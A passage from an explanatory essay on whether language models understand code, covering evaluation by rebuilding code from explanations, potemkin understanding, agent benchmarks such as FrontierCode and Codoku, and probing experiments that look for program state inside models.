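The line-by-line explanation does as well as the exact one, although it never mentions the largest number. It is a translation of the code into English, and the rebuilding model only has to translate it back. In the experiment by Li, Tworkowski and colleagues, step-by-step descriptions likewise helped a model solve contest problems far more than one-sentence ones did. Limiting the length of explanations makes copying harder but leaves less room for edge cases. Researchers could instead have a person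 check separately whether the explanation states the code's purpose.

Rebuilding can also hide mistakes. Suppose the original function is a correct version of g that starts m at the first item in the list. A model explains that the function "sets m to 0 and then finds the largest number in the list". The explanation gets the starting value wrong, but the rebuilding model can write code to find the largest number without that detail, and may well start m at the first item anyway. If it does, the new program passes every test and the faulty explanation gets full marks.

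This kind of repair is most likely when a function does something familiar and does it correctly, as the functions in HumanEval do. It is less of a problem with edited code. A program based on GPT-4's explanation of the edited get_min function would return the smallest element instead of the last one, so it would fail the tests. Rebuilding could therefore replace the human judge in the mutation experiments, at least for functions short enough to test thoroughly.

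Using the same model to explain the code and to rebuild it adds another risk. If the explanation is ambiguous, the model may still rebuild the program correctly, while a programmer would misread the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that programs from different models failed very similar sets of tests, so using a second model to rebuild the program may help less than hoped.

### Marking students' explanations automatically

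Teachers have begun to use rebuilding to mark "explain in plain English" questions, which are slow to mark by hand. The student writes an explanation, a language model turns it into code, and the student sees the code and its test results. Kerslake, Denny and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Reactions to LLM-Generated Feedback on Explain in Plain English Problems*, analysed 177 attempts by 21 students at four such exercises.

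Some students used the generated code and the tests to find and fix their mistakes. Others stopped describing the code's purpose and instead described each line until the model produced an exact copy. The BRACElet teachers wanted students to get beyond this kind of answer, which they called multistructural, but the computer marks it correct.

Kerslake and colleagues also found that the method wrongly passed some explanations and wrongly failed others. The feedback sometimes reinforced a student's misconception. They conclude that the method is an efficient way for most students to show what they understand, but are cautious about using it without supervision. The study had only 21 students, too few to estimate how often the marking goes wrong.

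### Is a tracing mistake a failure to understand?

People who know an algorithm well also make mistakes when they trace it by hand. Someone who can teach merge sort may still put two numbers in the wrong order. The undergraduates in the study by Nguyen, Le and colleagues got most of the outputs wrong, but many of them presumably understood more of the code than their scores suggest. It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people can't meet.

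Some of the models' errors do look like slips. Strings make up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of CWM's wrong answers, according to *Debugging code world models*. Models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, which makes it hard to copy or edit a string exactly, even when they follow the program correctly. Models also do much better when they reason step by step, which suggests that many mistakes come from having too little room to work through the intermediate steps.

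GPT-5's mistakes in *CoRE* were hardly concentrated on particular problems. If it had misunderstood certain problems, it should have failed on most of the programs that solve them. With the direct prompt, it was right on 95.4% of the programs. There are 4.3 programs per problem on average, so if its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got every program right on about 82% of the problems. The actual figure was only slightly higher, at 84.6%.

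Other errors follow a pattern that slips don't explain. GPT-4's answer for h is what a reader would get by assuming that the list stays the same length. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, looked for such patterns with a small programming language whose rules they gave to the model. In one version, they swapped the meanings of the plus and minus signs. The model had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error, such as a division by zero, and which rule it had broken.

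The open models that Marinov and colleagues tested did especially poorly with the changed rules. The researchers conclude that these models fall back on what they learned in training and don't apply the rules consistently. People would find the swapped signs confusing too, but a person who had the new rules in front of them and still added at every plus sign would not be following the program.

Researchers can tell slips from misunderstandings by asking a model about the same function several times with different inputs. If the model has misunderstood the function, its answers will fit the same wrong rule, while slips will vary. The October 2026 benchmark can't be used this way because it has only one answer from each model to each question. Until someone separates the two kinds of error, a wrong output is fairly weak evidence that a model has misunderstood a function. A right output is stronger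 evidence that it followed the code, because most outputs are hard to guess. Frequent slips still matter to anyone who relies on the model.

### Models that can run the code

Programmers now often use models as agents, which can run programs and read the results. An agent can find out what h returns by running it. *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that output prediction no longer measures reasoning in agents, because they can get outputs and intermediate values from a few commands. Researchers can turn the tools off, as in the October 2026 benchmark, but fewer and fewer people use models without them.

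Running a program shows what it does for one input, but an explanation has to be true for every input. An agent could run g on a hundred lists of positive numbers and still conclude that it always returns the largest number. To find the exception, the agent has to notice that m starts at 0 and think to try a list with no positive numbers. Some code is also dangerous to run, such as malware, or impossible to run, such as part of a larger system that isn't available.

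One kind of question about all inputs is whether two programs always do the same thing. In *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025) rewrote 11 small Python programs without changing their behaviour, for example by storing a value in an extra variable and copying it back. Seven chatbots failed to recognise the programs as equivalent in 41% of cases. The failure rate fell to 29% when the prompt mentioned the kinds of changes to expect. It ranged from 19% for Claude to 55% for Gemini, in versions from 2025 or earlier.

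In these cases the right answer was always "equivalent", so a chatbot that tended to report differences that weren't there would do badly. When Laneve and colleagues added programs with real bugs, the error rate without the hint fell to 24%. An agent could find many of those bugs by running both programs, but matching outputs, however many, would not prove the programs equivalent.

Codoku's puzzles are programs with gaps, which can't run until the gaps are filled. The solver must fill in the missing variables, numbers and operators so that the program takes a given path and returns a given value. One small example has eight gaps, and six of the 16,200 ways to fill them are correct. Li, Sun and colleagues gave 300 puzzles to five models working as agents, with up to an hour and $15 for each puzzle. The models solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best solved 54% of the large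 ones.

These scores leave plenty of room to compare strong models, and the researchers can generate new puzzles as needed. But agents could run any program they filled in, use an automatic checker and write their own search programs, so the scores partly measure skill at searching. Filling in gaps is also quite different from explaining a program somebody else wrote.

An agent that can run code can test its own explanation and correct it before anyone reads it. Its explanations may therefore be more accurate than one would expect from how well it predicts outputs without tools. To measure this, researchers would have to let agents run the code before explaining it, then test the explanations on inputs the agents hadn't tried.

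## Whether explaining well shows understanding in a machine

Students who explain code well also tend to trace and write it well, but a model that explains code well may not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason why a test that works for people may not work for a model.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

They start by observing that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. A student who thinks the middle line has eight will give the wrong definition and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A teacher who hears the right definition can rule out that mistake and nearly every other mistake students make, without having the student judge every poem.

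Mancoridis and colleagues also state this formally. An interpretation f labels each text x as a valid use of the concept (1) or an invalid one (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a smallest possible set of questions for which the following holds:

if a person's interpretation f has f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

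A person who explains that the function g returns the largest number in a list, or 0 if none is positive, could almost certainly say that g returns 0 for [-3, -1]. A model might give the same explanation and then say that g returns -1 for that list.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam written for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. That condition is stricter than necessary, because a model could also lose marks for mistakes that no person would make. The exam is invalid only if a model could misunderstand the concept and still answer every question correctly. Their definition of understanding also counts slips as misunderstandings, so someone who knows the rule for haikus but miscounts one line has, strictly speaking, the wrong interpretation.

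### Concepts that models could define but not use

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The concepts included analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, but no programs. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

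When a model had defined a concept correctly, it also had to apply the concept. In one task, it decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In another, it wrote an example under certain constraints, such as a game in which particular players have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. It also edited examples, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
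|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Guessing would get half of the classifying questions right, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to make a published rate of 1 mean guessing. An online reply, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves the published figures to make them easier to interpret.

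In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't fit the rhyme. A student who had learned the wrong rule would at least apply it consistently. To measure how often models contradict themselves, researchers asked each model for an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which of the two it had given. The answers conflicted about 32% of the time for GPT-4o, but less than 2% of the time for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

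Another test needed no human markers. After a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them, and marked its own answers. It went wrong in about 31% of cases. The researchers call this figure a lower bound because the test misses wrong answers that the model marks as right. But the figure also includes careless marking. In the paper's example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked its answer wrong.

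### Whether people and newer models do better

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't fail in these ways. They support this with examples of the models' mistakes, not with scores from people who took the same tests. Some of the material came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Readers who can all define a bias might well disagree about whether a post shows it.

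In programming, people also sometimes fail to use what they can explain. In the study by Lister, Fidge and Teague, 30% of the students who explained all four functions well did not write the program well. The comparison is inexact, because writing a new program takes more than applying an explanation of an old one. Still, a good explanation is not a keystone in the strict sense, even for students.

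One correct definition may be too little to go on, so the researchers also tried requiring several correct classifications before checking whether the model could answer ten more questions. The extra requirement helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, and a model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would meet it only about 35% of the time.

No one seems to have repeated these tests with the strongest models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), which changed calculation problems so that the usual method no longer applied and measured how often a model failed the changed version of a problem it could solve. The failure rate ranged from 3% to 36% across nine combinations of model and settings, and weaker models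 failed more. Letting a model reason first always reduced these failures but never eliminated them.

Several models gave exactly the wrong numbers that the researchers had predicted the standard method would produce. In another case, a model's comments correctly described a quantity as the average over a layer, but its calculation treated it as a value at the surface. A rater who scored only the comments would have missed the mistake.

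These results suggest that the gap between describing and using shrinks as models improve, at least for one kind of calculation. A version of this test for code would be easy to build. Researchers could keep only the functions that a model explains correctly, then ask it to predict their outputs on edge cases and make small changes to what they do. A computer could mark everything except the explanations.

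### Understanding as reliable performance

Some people hold that understanding something is just being able to explain, predict and use it reliably. We judge each other by these abilities. If a programmer can explain a payment system, predict what a change will do and repair the system when it breaks, we don't ask for more evidence that she understands it. On this view, GPT-4o's mistake with the rhyme shows that it understood ABAB poorly, and a model that stopped making such mistakes would understand it well.

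*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar case about reasoning. It argues that imitating the steps people go through is a form of reasoning, because it can lead a model to conclusions it didn't have before. It compares the process to the fast, automatic side of human thought. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) criticises linguists who call models' competence an illusion on the grounds that the models' design and training don't fit established theories. The paper is about ordinary language, but the same criticism could apply to anyone who dismisses a model's work on code without examining it.

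The strongest evidence for this view comes from real software projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of changes to open-source software. More than 20 developers who maintain the projects created it, spending over 40 hours on each task and writing criteria for whether they would accept the result. Some criteria are blocking, and a solution that fails any of these scores 0 however good the rest is.

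Many of the criteria test something close to comprehension. For example, a request might mention a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. A thorough programmer would find and fix both without being told to. Finding the second bug takes some knowledge of how the existing code behaves, which fluent writing can't replace.

When Cognition released the benchmark in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for the new model, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The new model did slightly worse at its highest effort setting than at the one below, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have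 been infeasible.

The argument about potemkins does little to weaken tests that ask a model to fix bugs in real projects, because fixing those bugs is itself the skill that employers want. An exam question about haikus matters only as a sign of something else. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score on a fair sample of tasks predicts performance on more tasks of the same kind.

But FrontierCode doesn't test explanations, so it can't show that a model that explains a program well can also change it. A coding agent may also reach a good solution by trial and error, without first understanding the code. The 49.1% figure is an average of partial marks, not the share of tasks solved. Cognition considers software engineering by agents "far from solved" because models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Some of these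 failures concern the author's intent more than the program's behaviour, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the code.

### Predicting text without understanding it

Khatib and colleagues, who tested whether explanations change when the code does, say they avoid the word "understanding" because of feedback on an earlier version of their paper. They write that language models predict the next piece of text from patterns in a vast amount of earlier text and "inherently are not understanding code". A few sentences later they make the weaker claim that we don't know whether models can understand code. They therefore speak only of summarizing.

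The weaker claim is easy to defend. GPT-4 failed to notice the edit to get_min, as one would expect of a system that repeats whatever usually goes with such code. A newer model that notices the edit may have learned to follow code, or it may have seen more patterns, including common bugs. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study of GPT-4 and other models that similarly concluded that a model's ability to generate content doesn't depend on understanding it.

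The stronger claim needs an argument that no amount of text could be enough. In a well-known 2020 version, Bender and Koller argued that a model that learns only from the form of text has nothing to connect words with their meanings. Applied to g, the argument would be that a programmer knows what a list of bids is and why someone wants the largest, while a model has learned only which words tend to accompany such a loop.

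This argument is more convincing for a program's purpose than for its behaviour. The purpose of g comes from an auction, which is outside the code. Its behaviour follows from the code and the rules of Java, which can both be written as text. "Predicting text" describes what a model produces, not how it does so, and the most dependable way to predict the text that follows "g([-3, -1]) returns" is to work out what g does. Many current models have also been trained by running the programs they write and rewarding them for the ones that work, so they don't learn only from the form of text.

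Khatib and colleagues also cite Anthropic's research into what happens inside models. They say it found signs that a model writing poetry may think a few words ahead, but that models don't follow logical steps in mathematics problems. These findings are relevant, but they can't show that models "inherently" lack understanding, because another model might work differently.

### Looking for the program's state inside a model

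If the dispute is about how a model arrives at its answers, researchers can look inside the model. Someone who traces g on the list [3, 8, 5] keeps track of m, which goes from 0 to 3 and then to 8. The values of a program's variables at a given moment are part of its state. A model might keep a similar record in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for such a record in a small model they trained themselves. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their programs used five instructions (move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put down a marker) and no loops or conditions.

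Each training example showed five grids before the program ran, the same grids afterwards, and then the program. The model learned only to predict the next piece of text in 500,000 such examples, which never showed the robot's position partway through a run. After training, it received new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. It succeeded 92.4% of the time.

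The researchers recorded the model's activations as it wrote each instruction, and ran the unfinished program to find where the robot would be at that point. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from the activations alone the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The most powerful probe scored 82.3%.

During the last quarter of training, the model's success rate at writing programs rose from about 25% to over 90%, and the probes' scores rose with it. This fits the idea that the model learned to track the robot, although any two abilities that improve during training would show the same pattern.

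A high score doesn't prove that the model had tracked anything. The activations might hold only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe could have learned to run the program itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, every instruction means something else; for example, "turn right" moves the robot forward. They calculated where the robot would be under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict this from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

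| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Intermediate | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Most powerful | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every new probe did worse, and this drop is evidence that the activations contain something specific to the original meanings. The 82.3% alone does not show this, because a probe can learn to compute part of the answer itself. The most powerful probe lost less than two points when left and right were swapped, so most of its score could come from its own computation.

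The bigger drop in the last column is harder to interpret because the robot's position is harder to work out in that version. All five instructions move or turn the robot, whereas picking up a marker normally does neither. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison because the task stays equally hard. Even there, the model had seen the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings only. Remembering those grids could have helped the original probe even if the model didn't track the steps in between.

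Jin and Rinard also looked for signs that the model anticipates the robot's later positions. Two instructions ahead, the best probe was right 77.3% of the time, while taking the true current state and assuming no change would be right 75.6% of the time. One instruction ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe, at 83.9% to 79.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the assumption, because the probe had to work out the current state from the activations. Even so, the evidence that the model anticipates later positions is weaker than the evidence that it tracks the current one.

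A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal record and see whether its output changes to match. Jin and Rinard cite an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues altered the internal record of the board in a model trained on Othello moves. The model's next moves fitted the altered board.

The Karel experiment is a good answer to the claim that predicting text can never teach a model anything about what programs do. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard didn't equip their model to do this. But their model is small, writes ten-line programs without loops, and doesn't explain anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a commercial model that explains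 a Java method keeps track of the variables.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Suppose a model explains g exactly, predicts its output for every list that anyone tries, and notices every edit. People who judge understanding by performance would say it understands g. They would change their minds if it failed on unfamiliar programs, or if it could explain g but not use the explanation. A potemkin test on programs could settle whether the model can use what it explains.

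Those who want an internal record would look for the value of m in the activations, with controls like Jin and Rinard's. It would be more convincing to change the recorded value from 8 to 20 partway through the list and check whether the model now predicts 20. If they found no record, they would suspect that the model relies on a shortcut and expect it to fail on some program that the shortcut doesn't fit. Both sides can test that prediction, so this disagreement is largely about facts.

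The evidence Khatib and colleagues would accept depends on which of their two claims is meant. If they mean that nobody knows whether models understand code, then evidence from inside a model should count, and their use of Anthropic's research suggests that they agree. If they mean that a system that predicts text can't understand anything by definition, no experiment could count against the claim. The disagreement is then about the word "understand", because someone who defines it that way can accept every result about g and still deny that the model understands.

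Whether a model comprehends code, in the sense of tracking a program's behaviour, depends on how well it performs. Someone who objects to using the word "comprehends" for a machine can call the same ability "reliable tracking". Either way, a programmer deciding whether to trust a model's explanation of a payment system needs to know how well the model does on code like hers. An internal record matters to her mainly because a model that has one is more likely to do well on code it hasn't been tested on.
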